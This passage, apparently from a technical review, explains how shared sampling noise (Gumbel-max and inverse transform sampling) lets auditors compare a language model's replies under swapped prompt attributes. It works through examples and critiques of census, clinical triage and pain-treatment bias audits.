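Call the maximum *mᵢ*. If *Eⱼ* equals *x*, the chance that *Eᵢ* exceeds *mᵢx* is exp(−*mᵢx*). The numbers are independent, so the chances for all the other tokens multiply to exp(−*Mx*), where *M* is the sum of their *mᵢ*. Averaging this over *x*, which has density e⁻ˣ, gives 1/(1 + *M*). The 1 is the value of the maximum for *j* itself, so the denominator is a sum over all tokens. Adding up the results for every token *j* that is possible in both runs gives

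*Probability of the same token = Σⱼ 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ)*

For "nurse", the maxima are 1, 5/3 and 2/3, which add up to 10/3, so the probability of getting "nurse" both times is 0.3. The probability for "engineer" is also 0.3. For "teacher", the maxima are 5/2, 5/2 and 1, which add up to 6, so the probability is 1/6. The probability of getting the same word both times is the sum of these three, about 0.77.

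The split between engineers and teachers follows from these figures. Adam is a teacher with probability 1/5, and both he and Anna are teachers with probability 1/6. In the remaining 1/30 of cases, Anna was a nurse, because stability prevents an engineer from becoming a teacher. Since 1/5 of all replies change from "nurse" to something else, one in six of those changes leads to "teacher" and the other five to "engineer".

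| Method | Probability of the same word | What a changed "nurse" becomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent draws | 0.34 | engineer 71%, teacher 29% |
| Inverse transform: nurse, teacher, engineer | 0.60 | teacher |
| Gumbel-max | 0.77 | engineer 83%, teacher 17% |
| Inverse transform: nurse, engineer, teacher | 0.80 | engineer |
| Highest possible | 0.80 | engineer |

With independent draws, two runs would agree only 38% of the time even if the name stayed Anna, so the swap accounts for very little of the disagreement. With any of the samplers that share noise, two runs would always agree if nothing changed.

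### The highest possible agreement

No method can keep a token more often than the smaller of its two probabilities. In the example, these minimums are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so the limit across all tokens is their sum, 0.8. More generally, the limit is 1 − *d*, where *d* is the total variation distance, the amount of probability the swap moves from some tokens to others. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. A pairing that reaches the limit is called a maximal coupling.

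A maximal coupling is easy to construct for one pair of distributions. The program keeps the original token with probability *q*/*p*, or always if *q* is larger than *p*. Otherwise it draws a new token from those that gained probability, in proportion to their gains. But the program needs both distributions for the second draw. Lorberbom and colleagues and Daliri and colleagues both prove that a sampler with access to only one distribution and the noise cannot reach the maximum for every pair.

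A short version of the proof by Daliri and colleagues uses three prompts. One allows only "nurse" and "engineer", another only "nurse" and "teacher", and the third only "engineer" and "teacher", each word with probability one half. Any two of these prompts, taken alone, can agree at most half the time. When all three run with the same noise, at most one pair can agree, because two agreeing pairs would need a word that all three prompts allow, and there is none. The three agreement probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, so at least one pair agrees no more than a third of the time, below the one half it could reach alone. The same limit applies to an auditor who compares several names or racial groups using the same noise.

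Gumbel-max does at least as well as the general bound

*Probability of the same token ≥ (1 − d) / (1 + d)*

To see why, suppose token *j* became more likely. Multiplying the top and bottom of its term in the formula by *pⱼ* gives *pⱼ* divided by a sum that is no larger than the sum of max(*pᵢ*, *qᵢ*). The same argument works with *qⱼ* for a token that became less likely. The terms therefore add up to at least (1 − *d*)/(1 + *d*), which is the sum of the minimums divided by the sum of the maximums. In the job example, *d* is 0.2 and the bound is 0.67. Gumbel-max therefore changes the token less than twice as often as a maximal coupling would. If a swap moves 1% of the probability, the token changes between 1% and 2% of the time.

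*Gumbel-max List Sampling for Distribution Coupling with Multiple Samples* (Rowan, Phan and Khisti, 2025) extends the bound to cases where one side draws several tokens. It also shows that a single known token is drawn again after the swap with probability at least *q*/(*p* + *q*), where *p* and *q* are the token's probabilities before and after the swap. For Anna's "nurse" this bound is 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, well below the true 60%, but an auditor can calculate it without knowing the rest of the distribution.

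Inverse transform sampling has no comparable guarantee, and it can do very badly with a large vocabulary. Suppose 100 tokens each have a probability of 0.01, and a swap moves all of the first token's probability to the last one. Each token in between keeps its probability, but its stretch of the interval moves back by one place, so the same random number now picks the next token. Only the last token can be picked both times, so the two runs agree 1% of the time, when 99% is possible. Gumbel-max keeps the same token 98% of the time. The same shift happens in the job example under the order nurse, teacher, engineer, where no teacher remains a teacher even though the word's probability doesn't change.

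Results from speculative decoding suggest that Gumbel-max usually comes close to the maximum possible agreement for real language models. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and a large model checks them, which saves time when the guesses match the large model's choices. The standard version uses a maximal coupling. Daliri and colleagues instead give both models the same Gumbel noise, so that the large model's output does not depend on which small model made the guesses. Rowan and colleagues compared the two versions using Qwen 2.5 models with 7 billion and 0.5 billion parameters.

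| Test set | Tokens per call to the large model, maximal coupling | Tokens per call, shared Gumbel noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 4.18 | 4.16 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 3.75 | 3.69 |
| NaturalReasoning (reasoning questions) | 3.43 | 3.32 |

Shared noise causes a loss of between 0.5% and 3%. The pairs of distributions here come from two models given the same text, whereas an audit would use one model and two texts. In both cases, the formula depends only on the probabilities.

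### A comparison on whole replies

Chatzi and colleagues compared Gumbel-max with inverse transform sampling on Llama 3 8B-Instruct, keeping the vocabulary in the same order throughout. They generated replies to 2,000 questions that people had put to chatbots. They then made two altered versions of each reply, 4,000 in all, by replacing one randomly chosen token, in the first half for one version and in the second half for the other. The model regenerated everything after the replaced token with either the original noise or fresh noise, and they measured the edit distance between the new ending and the old one.

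Reusing the noise kept the new ending closer to the original than fresh noise did, whichever sampler the model used, as in the tests of top-k and top-p sampling. Gumbel-max endings were closer than inverse transform endings. This makes Gumbel-max useful for isolating the effect of a swap, since fewer unrelated words change. The experiment has no independent record of what would have happened, so it cannot show that Gumbel-max endings are more accurate.

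### The argument from choice theory

Ravfogel and colleagues offer a different reason to prefer Gumbel noise. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modelled choice by giving each option a fixed value, adding normally distributed noise to each value, and assuming that the person chooses the option with the largest total. Suppose a language model's sampler has the same form, with the logits as the fixed values and noise that is independent and identically distributed across tokens. If there are more than two tokens, the noise must follow the Gumbel distribution for the sampler to reproduce the model's probabilities.

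The proof relies on a 1977 result by the mathematical psychologist John Yellott about Luce's choice axiom. The axiom requires the odds between two options to stay the same when other options are removed. A language model's probabilities have this property. If a filter removes "teacher" from Anna's options, "nurse" and "engineer" still have odds of 5 to 3. Normally distributed noise can match the odds for one set of options, but it generally gets them wrong for a smaller set.

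This uniqueness result applies only to samplers of Thurstone's form. Inverse transform sampling uses a single random number rather than separate noise for each token, so the theorem does not rule it out. Ravfogel and colleagues say they use Thurstone mainly as a precedent, and they accept that other stable samplers exist.

The practical arguments are perhaps more persuasive. Gumbel-max does not depend on how the vocabulary is numbered, needs no training, and is easy to add to existing software. Some software, such as vLLM, already uses an equivalent rule. When a reply comes from such a system, Gumbel-max describes the sampler that produced it, so the auditor does not have to choose between hypothetical mechanisms.

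### When stability is the wrong assumption

Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, argue that stability needs support from domain knowledge, and that it can permit the kind of result it seems designed to exclude. In their example, a patient's outcome is "bad", "better" or "best", with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. One untreated patient's outcome was "better". If doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse, that patient's outcome with treatment should be "better" or "best".

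Stability still allows "bad" because its ratio is 1 and the ratio for "better" is 0.67, so "bad" has become more likely relative to "better" even though its own probability is the same. Under Gumbel-max, about 6% of patients like this one would have had a bad outcome with treatment. Under inverse transform sampling, with the outcomes ordered from bad to best, none would, because the random number must have been between 0.2 and 0.5, and with treatment that range contains only "better" and "best".

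Stability treats the outcomes as unordered labels, which seems reasonable for jobs or colours, but triage levels and pain scores have a natural order. An auditor who believes that a swap can raise a patient's triage level but never lower it would need a sampler that respects this order, and Gumbel-max may not.

Haugh and Singal consider all the mechanisms that fit the known probabilities instead of choosing one. In their example, a woman died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans, and a court wants to know the probability that the scans would have saved her. Their method finds the lowest and highest values this probability could take. It can also restrict the search to stable mechanisms, or to those in which a better policy never leads to a worse outcome. They used it to show that Gumbel-max is not the only stable mechanism, which settled a question that Oberst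 and Sontag had left open.

The job example is small enough to work out such bounds by hand. If the model wrote "nurse" for Anna, the probability that it would have written "nurse" for Adam could be anything from 0 to 60%. Requiring stability fixes it at 60%. But among the cases where "nurse" changes, the share that become "teacher" could still be anything from none to all. The two inverse transform orders give the two extremes, and Gumbel-max gives one in six.

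### Learning a sampler for the task

Lorberbom and colleagues treat the sampler as something to optimise. Researchers often want to estimate the average difference between two conditions, such as two treatments, by scoring each outcome and subtracting. Every sampler with the right probabilities gives the same average difference in the long run, but the difference varies more from pair to pair under some samplers than others. With lower variance, fewer pairs are needed for a precise estimate.

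Their main design first uses shared noise to choose one of several hidden groups. A neural network then computes a separate distribution for each group, and the sampler applies Gumbel-max to the chosen group's distribution. The design forces the group distributions to average to the original probabilities, so it doesn't change how often each outcome occurs. With only one group, this is ordinary Gumbel-max. Training adjusts the groups to reduce variance in the comparisons the researcher cares about.

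The table shows the variance in a test with two opposite distributions, one whose probabilities rise from the first outcome to the last and one whose probabilities fall. The scores rise with the order of the outcomes in one version of the test and go up and down in the other.

| Method | Variance, rising scores | Variance, scores that go up and down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent draws | 2.73 | 0.83 |
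| Gumbel-max | 2.46 | 0.50 |
| Inverse transform | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Learned sampler | 2.00 | 0.21 |
| Lowest possible for the pair | 0.60 | 0.11 |

When the scores follow the order of the outcomes, inverse transform sampling is optimal and Gumbel-max is barely better than independent draws. When they do not, inverse transform sampling is worse than independent draws and the learned sampler does best. The learned sampler also had lower variance than the fixed ones in tests based on the sepsis simulator of Oberst and Sontag. But its advantage depends on training for a narrow set of comparisons. In a separate test of how often outcomes matched, it came close to the maximum on distributions similar to those it had trained on, but did only about as well as Gumbel-max when trained on a very wide range.

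An auditor estimating an average gap between groups has good reason to choose a sampler for its low variance, because the choice does not affect the average. Low variance is a much weaker reason when the question is what one patient would have been told. With a sampler trained to make paired outcomes similar, the auditor will tend to find that a swap made little difference to that patient, and no experiment on the replies could show that this finding was wrong. Lorberbom and colleagues acknowledge that some will find their approach unprincipled for this reason, and reply that it leaves researchers responsible for choosing a criterion that suits the task.

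## How long do two replies stay comparable once the prompt differs?

The agreement rates in the job example apply to a single word, but a reply can contain hundreds. Changing the prompt alters every next-token distribution in the reply, usually by very little. Eventually one of these changes leads the model to choose a different token. From then on, the two replies differ in their earlier words as well as in their prompts, which makes further differences more likely.

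Suppose the next token matches 99% of the time as long as two replies have matched so far. Under Gumbel-max, this happens when the swap moves between 0.5% and 1% of the probability at each step. The first 100 tokens are then identical in about 37% of pairs (0.99¹⁰⁰), and half of all pairs have diverged by the 69th token.

| Agreement per token | 25 tokens identical | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
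| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 78% | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

In real replies, the chance that a token changes varies from one position to the next. Swapping Anna for Adam in the prompt may barely affect "works as a" but change the job word that follows in almost a quarter of cases. Whatever the pattern, the length of the replies strongly affects whether they stay comparable.

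### Noise that falls out of step

The noise is also tied to a position in the reply. In the equations of Chatzi and colleagues, step 12 of the rerun uses the noise from step 12 of the original run, whatever the model is writing at that point. If the rerun contains one extra word, every later word is chosen with the noise originally used for the word after it.

One continuation in Ravfogel and colleagues contains such an insertion. GPT2-XL wrote about a species native to Mexico, Central America "and parts of South America. Named after the Spanish poet". After the model was edited, the same noise gave "and parts of southern South America. The typical color". If each word and full stop is one token, "southern" gets the noise originally used for "South", "South" gets the noise for "America", and each later token is also shifted by one step. "South America" and the full stop still appeared, presumably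 because the model gave them probabilities close to 1. Many more words are plausible at the start of a new sentence, and there the model used the noise that had originally picked "after".

Noise from the wrong position makes two replies agree about as often as fresh noise would. Two independent draws of Anna's job agree only 38% of the time, and the rate is about the same when an extra word pushes her job one position later, even if its probabilities haven't changed. A word with a probability of 98% would still match at least 96% of the time. After such a shift, the replies therefore still agree on most predictable words, but agreement on the open choices, which are often the ones an auditor cares about, is mostly chance again.

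### Captain Lyra and Captain Maeve

Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct for a short fantasy story about a captain, with either a happy or a sad ending. The model wrote about Captain Lyra, who sails the *Maelstrom's Fury* in search of the Golden Isle. When she touches the gold there, the island fades, and she realises she has given up her crew and family for nothing. The researchers then changed one detail in the first sentence and had the model regenerate the remaining 151 words.

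| Change to the first sentence | Noise | Identical words before the first difference | New ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Lyra" to "Maeve" | Fresh | 3 | She learns that the price of eternal youth is never to find it |
| "Lyra" to "Maeve" | Original | 28 | She is reunited with her lost love |
| New name for the ship | Original | 57 | A rival captain defeats her |
| "sea" to "blue" | Original | 3 | She is reunited with her lost love |
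| "trusty" removed | Original | 147 | Almost unchanged: she is "lost at sea" |

Maeve's story followed the original for much longer with the original noise than with fresh noise. The first difference was trivial, with "she finally spotted" replacing "Lyra finally spotted". A few words later the stories diverged permanently, and a sad ending became a happy one.

An auditor who scored the endings would record a flip here, and with this noise, changing the name did cause it. But the flip doesn't show that the model associates the name Maeve with happy endings, because replacing "sea" with "blue", an edit with no plausible link to bias, produced much the same reunion.

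The "blue" story also shows that two replies can match again after they first differ. It differs from the original at the fourth word, with "she'd" for "she had", and then matches it for another 34 words. "She'd" and "she had" probably take the same number of tokens, in which case the later words still lined up with the same noise. The researchers picked this handful of stories as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often a harmless edit changes an ending.

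### Drift over thousands of replies

The experiment that compared Gumbel-max with inverse transform sampling used 2,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Chatzi and colleagues chose each replacement token by removing the original from the distribution and sampling again from the more likely of the remaining tokens, so the edit was usually something the model could plausibly have written.

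The Gumbel-max experiments used two models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Reusing the noise kept both models' replies closer to the original, but Llama's stayed closer than Ministral's whether the noise was reused or fresh, so an auditor can't assume that one model's rate of drift applies to another.

The researchers varied the temperature and then, at a temperature of 0.6, the cut-offs for top-p and top-k sampling. Reusing the noise has no advantage at the low end of each range. With *k* at 1 or a temperature close to zero, for example, the sampler always takes the most likely token, so the original noise and fresh noise give the same text and any difference comes from the edit. As the temperature rises or the filter loosens, fresh noise causes more of the difference between two replies, so reusing the original noise removes more of that difference.

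Edit distance counts an extra word as a single insertion, so two replies still score as almost identical when one added word shifts the rest of the text. But it also counts changing "admit" to "discharge" as a small edit, even though that reverses the decision. The prompts asked for short replies, so the results are weak evidence about text that runs to thousands of tokens.

### The same prompt, a different model

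Ravfogel and colleagues measured drift with the prompt held constant and the model altered. Their 500 Wikipedia openings were five words long, and each continuation ran to at most 25 tokens. Apart from the edits about the Louvre and koalas, they tested three broader changes:

- gender steering, which shifts the model's internal representations of men's biographies to resemble those of women's;
- a similar adjustment meant to make answers more truthful;
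- instruction tuning, which is extra training on following instructions.

Gender steering and the other broad changes moved the text further than the 10 to 15% of the two factual edits.

The paper's random samples, five continuations per altered model, may help explain these averages. After each factual edit, four of the five continuations were identical to the originals. That would correspond to about 99.1% agreement per token, although ten continuations are far too few for a reliable estimate. The other two changed a lot; after the koala edit, for example, one continuation placed a species that has nothing to do with koalas in Switzerland instead of Mexico. Gender steering changed all five of its sampled continuations, even though few of them had anything to do with gender.

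Biographies, where gender steering ought to matter, are harder to interpret. In one, the steering changed an assistant professor's field from education to microbiology and location from Illinois to San Francisco, but left "his research" unchanged. The model may associate women with microbiology, or a small early change may have altered the words that followed. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute much of the drift in their results to small differences in token choice that accumulate.

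Nearly half of the Louvre sentences still named Paris after the edit, which is similarly ambiguous. The edit may have failed in some of these, but three of the thirteen openings already mention Paris, so sentences that began that way would have kept the word whether or not the edit worked. All 75 of the selected original sentences also named Paris, so where the model itself had chosen the word, the recovered noise makes it more likely to choose it again.

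### Shared noise preserves tokens, not meaning

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object to this pull towards the original token. Learning that the sampler picked a token can raise the probability that it picks the same token in the counterfactual, and never lowers it. That is reasonable if the token means the same thing in both situations, but they argue that it often doesn't.

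In the paper's example, a language model plays an adventure game by choosing between numbered options. It meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. The question is what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. The probabilities below are added for illustration.

| Option | With the bear | Probability | With the lion | Probability |
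| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Face the bear | 0.2 | A cautious action | 0.4 |
| 2 | Hide | 0.4 | Face the lion | 0.2 |
| 3 | Run away | 0.4 | A cautious action | 0.4 |

Option 2 is the only one that became less likely, so under counterfactual stability no other choice can turn into it. The 20% of runs that pick option 2 with the lion must all come from the 40% that picked it with the bear. An agent that hid from the bear therefore faces the lion half the time, compared with 20% for an agent we know nothing about. Hiding from the bear makes the agent seem more reckless with the lion only because the two actions have the same option number.

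Many audits can easily avoid this problem. A triage level of 2 means the same for every patient, and an auditor who uses multiple-choice questions can keep the options in the same order. Pona and colleagues also note that the noise is undefined for an option that exists only in the second situation, and they fill the gap with zeros in their comparison. This gap arises when an auditor recovers noise for the available options alone, but not when the auditor replays saved generator states, which provide noise for the whole vocabulary.

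Replies are harder to compare when they are free text. Pona and colleagues repeated the gender-steering experiment on GPT2-XL, prompting it with the first eight tokens of a biography. One prompt was "Also a traditional reporter, this New Jersey", and the original model went on to describe a career in news that included founding a website. With the same noise, the steered model repeated two words, "native went", and then described college and a law degree. A classifier labelled the first person a journalist and the second an attorney. The second label is debatable because that biography also says she edits a weekly column, but the two texts clearly have little in common after those two words.

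### Carrying over a category

Their remedy is to carry over what the reply meant. Someone first defines a set of categories, such as cautious and courageous, or a list of professions, and a classifier or an annotation assigns each reply to one of them. The method then has three steps:

1. Infer the noise behind the category of the original reply. The exact words play no further part.
2. Apply that noise to the changed situation to get a distribution over categories there.
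3. Turn the category back into a reply. Each possible reply in the new situation gets a weight equal to its ordinary probability times the probability that it belongs to the category, divided by the category's total probability.

In the game, the agent is cautious 80% of the time with either animal. If the noise belongs to the category and the category's probabilities don't change, a cautious agent stays cautious. The third step then picks option 1 or option 3 with probability 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 each, so the agent never faces the lion.

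Pona and colleagues prove that averaging these counterfactuals over all possible noise recovers the model's ordinary probabilities, so the method doesn't distort the overall rates. It also works by sampling alone, without the model's internal scores, so it can be used on a hosted model.

They tested it on 250 biographies with gender steering, and on Reddit comments in which they replaced the last token of the prompt. The table shows how often the most likely category after the change differed from the original one. They fixed the categories beforehand in some tests and used another language model to generate topics from the texts in others.

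| Test | Model | Shared token noise | Category carried over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies, profession | GPT2-XL | 40% | 4% |
| Biographies, proposed topics | GPT2-XL | 38% | 12% |
| Comments, emotion | GPT2-XL | 32% | 2% |
| Comments, emotion | Llama 3.2 1B | 37% | 5% |
| Comments, proposed topics | GPT2-XL | 54% | 27% |
| Comments, proposed topics | Llama 3.2 1B | 67% | 41% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it appears, because a method that preserves a category should score well on a test of whether the category stayed the same. A second measure has the same flaw. The third compares several counterfactuals of one original with each other. The new method's counterfactuals were more alike than the other method's in 72 to 82% of cases, but this doesn't show that any of them is what the model would have written.

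Pona and colleagues also checked how often the original category became more likely than it would be in fresh samples. If the noise preserved no meaning, this should happen about half the time. With shared token noise, it happened in 59 to 73% of biographies, 67 to 68% of comments sorted by emotion, and only 47 to 48% of comments sorted by proposed topic. So in these small models, the token noise preserved some meaning in most of the tests, but apparently none in the two that sorted comments by proposed topic.

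Carrying over a category also assumes that the chosen categories are neither too broad nor too narrow and that the classifier is right. The profession classifier had an F1 score of 0.85 and the emotion classifier 0.63, on a standard accuracy scale where 1 is perfect. The method also needs a rule for turning noise into a category, and data can't determine which rule is right, just as they can't determine which token sampler is right. In the opioid example, a stable rule gives every Black patient who was refused the drug the same one-in-five chance of a different answer, whatever the wording of the reply.

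The result of a bias audit can depend on which category is carried over. If steering towards women's biographies turns journalists into attorneys, Pona and colleagues treat the new profession as a side effect to remove. But an auditor may be looking for that effect, and holding the profession constant would hide it. Carrying over a category suits features the auditor wants to hold fixed, such as the patient's symptoms in a generated case summary, but not the outcome under test.

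### Long answers and long reasoning

Shared noise works best when the decision comes early and at a known position, as in a reply that starts with "yes" or "no". The sampler then applies the same noise to the same choice before the two replies have diverged.

The evidence suggests that similarity between replies depends on both the length of the text and how well the model predicts it. In the tests by McNichols and colleagues, reusing recovered noise raised an untrained model's similarity to the original from 0.314 to 0.560 on pupils' short summaries, but only from 0.305 to 0.402 on the longer essays. After training on student writing, the same step raised similarity from 0.382 to 0.795 on summaries and from 0.290 to 0.733 on essays, so most of the disadvantage of length disappeared. These figures probably overstate the similarity an ordinary rerun would achieve, because the prompt included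 the student's text and the system scaled the noise down. The trained model also largely did not follow the instruction to write for a different score, and agreement with the target score fell to about zero, so the replies may have stayed similar simply because changing the prompt had little effect.

Replies are much harder to compare when the model reasons at length before answering. Even with 99.9% agreement per token, two 5,000-token chains of reasoning have less than a 1% chance of being identical. Once they differ, their lengths usually differ too, so the answer might start at step 4,800 in one run and step 5,050 in the other, and the two answers would be sampled with unrelated noise. Such pairs can disagree almost as often as two separate runs would, even if the model is unbiased. Pairing the replies also loses most of its benefit for precision.

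When almost any edit to the prompt might have changed the answer, the counterfactual reply is still well defined, because the sampler would have produced it from that noise, but it gives weaker evidence about the attribute. An auditor can check for this by making an edit that shouldn't matter, such as changing the day of the week the patient arrived, and counting how often the decision changes.

One way to limit the drift is to copy the original reasoning into the rerun, changing the attribute wherever it appears, and regenerate only the answer. The answer is then sampled with the same noise as in the original run. This tests whether the attribute affects the decision when the reasoning is fixed, so it misses any bias that works by changing the reasoning, which may well be most of the bias.

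An auditor who controls the sampler could also give the answer its own sequence of random numbers, starting at the token that ends the reasoning. The first token of the answer would then get the same noise in both runs, however long the reasoning was. The model's probabilities would stay the same, because the sampler would still use each random number only once within a reply. But the system would have to generate the original reply this way too, so the technique can't help with existing replies. It also doesn't help if the two chains of reasoning have reached different conclusions before the answer begins.

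## What has an audit of this kind found?

Chatzi and colleagues looked for bias in short, structured records, which can drift less than a story can. They had a model invent people for a census, changed each person's sex or race, and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. Most of the invented men earned less when regenerated as women, and changing race shifted people's education and occupation. But the experiment was small, and some features of its design may have contributed to these patterns.

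### The census experiment

The prompt asked for "census data of 50 fictional people". It told the model to choose each person's race from six categories based on the 2020 US census: White, Black, Asian American, Native American (including Alaska Natives), Pacific Islander (including Native Hawaiians), and other or multiracial. Every record listed the person's attributes in the same order:

*name, age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, number of children, occupation, income, education*

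Chatzi and colleagues ran this prompt three times on each of two models, with different seeds and a temperature of 0.8. Neither model kept to 50 people.

| Model | People in each run | Total | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B-Instruct | 45, 34, 48 | 127 | 72 | 55 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 72, 42, 44 | 158 | 79 | 79 |

The researchers discarded 13 people on Llama's lists whose income was exactly zero, which left 114. They also dropped reruns that produced an incomplete record, but did not report how many.

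The researchers changed each remaining person's sex and, separately, changed their race to each of the five others. For Llama, that makes up to 114 sex swaps and 570 race swaps. In each rerun, the model received the prompt and its own list up to the swapped attribute, so the people earlier on the list stayed the same.

The first version of the paper, from 2024, covered only Llama and regenerated everything after the swap. Chatzi and colleagues published a version in 2025 that added Ministral and a second kind of rerun, which separates two ways sex can affect income. The findings below are for Llama.

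### Total and direct effects

The total effect of a swap includes every change that follows from it. To compute it for sex and income, the auditor changes the sex and lets the model regenerate all later attributes, including occupation. To compute the direct effect, the auditor changes the sex, keeps the original attributes between sex and income, and lets the model regenerate only income.

Write *Y(s, m)* for the income the model gives a person of sex *s* with in-between attributes *m*, using the original noise. If the original person was a woman with attributes *m*, and the model would have given her attributes *m′* as a man, then

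*Total effect = Y(man, m′) − Y(woman, m)*

*Direct effect = Y(man, m) − Y(woman, m)*

Suppose the model generates a woman who works as a nurse and earns $60,000. When her sex is changed to male and everything else is regenerated, the result is a man who works as an engineer and earns $80,000, so the total effect is $20,000. If the job is kept as nurse, the man earns $65,000, so the direct effect is $5,000. The other $15,000 comes from the change of job and any other changes that affect income. The direct effect resembles unequal pay for the same work, while the total effect also includes being given different work. The two effects can have opposite signs, and the total effect can be zero even when the direct effect is not, because the change of job can cancel it out.

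The direct effect is also less affected by shifts in token position. When the text before the income stays the same length, the model samples the income with the same noise as in the original run. In a total-effect rerun, "nurse" might become "software engineer", which can take more tokens and cause the model to sample the income with different noise. Some of a total effect may therefore be random variation that using the same noise would have removed.

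Both effects depend on the order in which the model writes the attributes, because an attribute can influence only the text that comes after it.

| Swap | Outcome | Attributes that can change in between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | Income | Citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, children, occupation |
| Race | Occupation | Ethnicity, marital status, children |
| Race | Education | Ethnicity, marital status, children, occupation, income |

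Income comes before education in these records, so sex cannot affect income through education, though in real life a large part of the effect might arise that way. The model also generates a degree based on the job and salary it has already written, whereas people usually study first. Because race comes after sex, changing a woman to a man can also change the person's race, and the total effect on income then includes any effect of the change in race.

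An auditor who asked for education before occupation could therefore get different total effects from the same model. The effects are specific to the layout of the text, so an audit should use the same layout as the system it is meant to test.

### Sex and income

Most of the men on Llama's lists would have had lower incomes as women. Some of the women would have earned more as men, and others less. Yet men and women had the same median income in the original data, so an auditor who compared only the medians would have found no gap.

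This combination is a little odd. If the model treated men relabelled as women like any other women, they should earn about as much as the women already on the lists, and so about as much as they did before. If most of them earn less, that could be due to chance or to something the model wrote before stating their sex.

The name could explain the lopsided pattern in Llama's results. It comes first in the record, so it stays the same when the sex is swapped, and a man called Robert becomes a woman called Robert. Suppose the model gives slightly lower incomes to people whose name and sex don't match, and also gives lower incomes to women. Both effects would then lower the incomes of men relabelled as women, but they would work against each other for women relabelled as men. This is a guess, but an auditor could test it by swapping the name together with the sex, as the EQUITRIAGE audit did.

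The discarded records, 13 of 127 people or about a tenth of the sample, could also affect the results. A woman with no income might have had a salary as a man, and the analysis misses that change if she is removed. If the researchers kept reruns in which an income fell to zero, the analysis could count falls to zero but not rises from zero, which would skew the results towards decreases.

Chatzi and colleagues conclude that the model is biased and also inconsistent in how it relates sex to income, since women's incomes moved in both directions. That evidence alone doesn't establish the inconsistency. If the probabilities in the job example stayed the same but "teacher" stood for an income of $40,000, "nurse" for $60,000 and "engineer" for $80,000, changing Anna to Adam would move probability from the middle income to the highest and leave the probability of the lowest unchanged. That change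 only favours men. But the Gumbel-max sampler ignores the order of the incomes, so the income would still fall in one pair in thirty, while rising in one in five.

### Race, education and occupation

The researchers scored each person's education from 1 (high school) to 5 (a doctorate or a professional degree such as law or medicine), then averaged the change in score for each pair of original and new races. For every original race, a change to at least one other race would have raised or lowered the average score considerably.

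That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because each race has five alternatives and the groups are small. If Llama's 114 people had been spread evenly over six races, each group would have had 19. Suppose a group has 10 people, and the swap has no systematic effect but changes the text enough to move half of them up or down one level at random. The average change for one alternative race would then typically be about 0.2 of a level up or down. If the five averages were independent, the largest would usually be about a third of a level, so some race would seem to make a difference even though none did.

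The scoring also adds some noise. "Bachelor's" scores 3, while "Undergraduate", "College" and "Some college" score 2. A rerun that replaces "Bachelor's" with "Undergraduate" therefore counts as a drop of one level, although the two words can describe the same person.

The finding about occupation is more specific. If the Asian Americans on Llama's lists had been Black or African American, their jobs would have shifted from science, technology, engineering and mathematics towards the humanities. This matches a familiar stereotype, and random disturbance wouldn't be expected to shift jobs in that particular direction. But the finding covers only one of 30 possible ordered pairs of races, and only part of a sample of 114 people. The name again stays the same, so the model may be generating a job for someone with an Asian name and a Black identity. If its output is influenced by the name as well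 as the label, the result could understate how differently it treats the two groups.

### Three lists from one prompt

The people in each sample were not generated independently, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. The model generates each person with the earlier part of the list as input, so it may avoid repeating a job or balance the sexes. Ministral's exact split of 79 men and 79 women is at most a weak hint of such balancing, since it would have about a 6% chance of occurring if each person's sex were an independent coin toss. An early run of well-paid women could also affect everyone later in the same list. The sample is in some ways closer to three lists per model than to 114 or 158 separate people, and all the lists came from the same prompt.

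The paper reports no significance tests for the bias results and no comparison with independent resampling. That comparison might not take much extra work, because the researchers released the original and counterfactual records. The notes on their code, as reproduced in the open-source software directory Ecosyste.ms (2024), also indicate that the script for the bias experiment can generate records with fresh noise.

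A harmless swap would be at least as informative, because a change in income after a change of sex could reflect a general sensitivity to wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested this with medical questions by changing the patient's gender in some descriptions and paraphrasing others. The answers changed at nearly the same rate in both cases. In the census experiment, an auditor could change each person's age by a year and measure how often and how far the income changes. If it changes as often and as far as it does after a change of sex, the income results are little evidence of an effect specific to sex.

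### Later audits

No later bias audit appears to have replayed a model's Gumbel noise, so the full method's published results cover only two models, both from 2024 and with about 8 billion parameters each. Other audits have controlled the noise in simpler ways.

One option is to remove the randomness by having the model always pick the most likely token. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*. They added a single phrase about a patient's background to a case, so any change in the triage level came from that phrase. But this kind of audit measures only the model's top choice. If a phrase lowers the probability of an urgent rating from 95% to 55%, the top choice stays the same, but a system that samples its answers would miss the urgent rating 45% of the time instead of 5%.

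The pain audit by Young and Matthews comes closer to counterfactual token generation because it pairs replies on a shared seed. They described each patient as a man or woman of one of four races and compared the replies for every other identity with those for a White man on the same case and seed. They used six cases they had prepared with help from a language model and 50 that a clinician had written for Q-Pain, a public dataset for studying bias in pain treatment. They analysed 58,080 replies across 24 combinations of model and settings.

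Each reply gave a pain rating from 0 to 10, then a treatment decision, then one sentence of explanation. This format suited a shared seed because, in models that did not reason first, the rating and the decision came within the first few tokens, before the replies had much chance to diverge.

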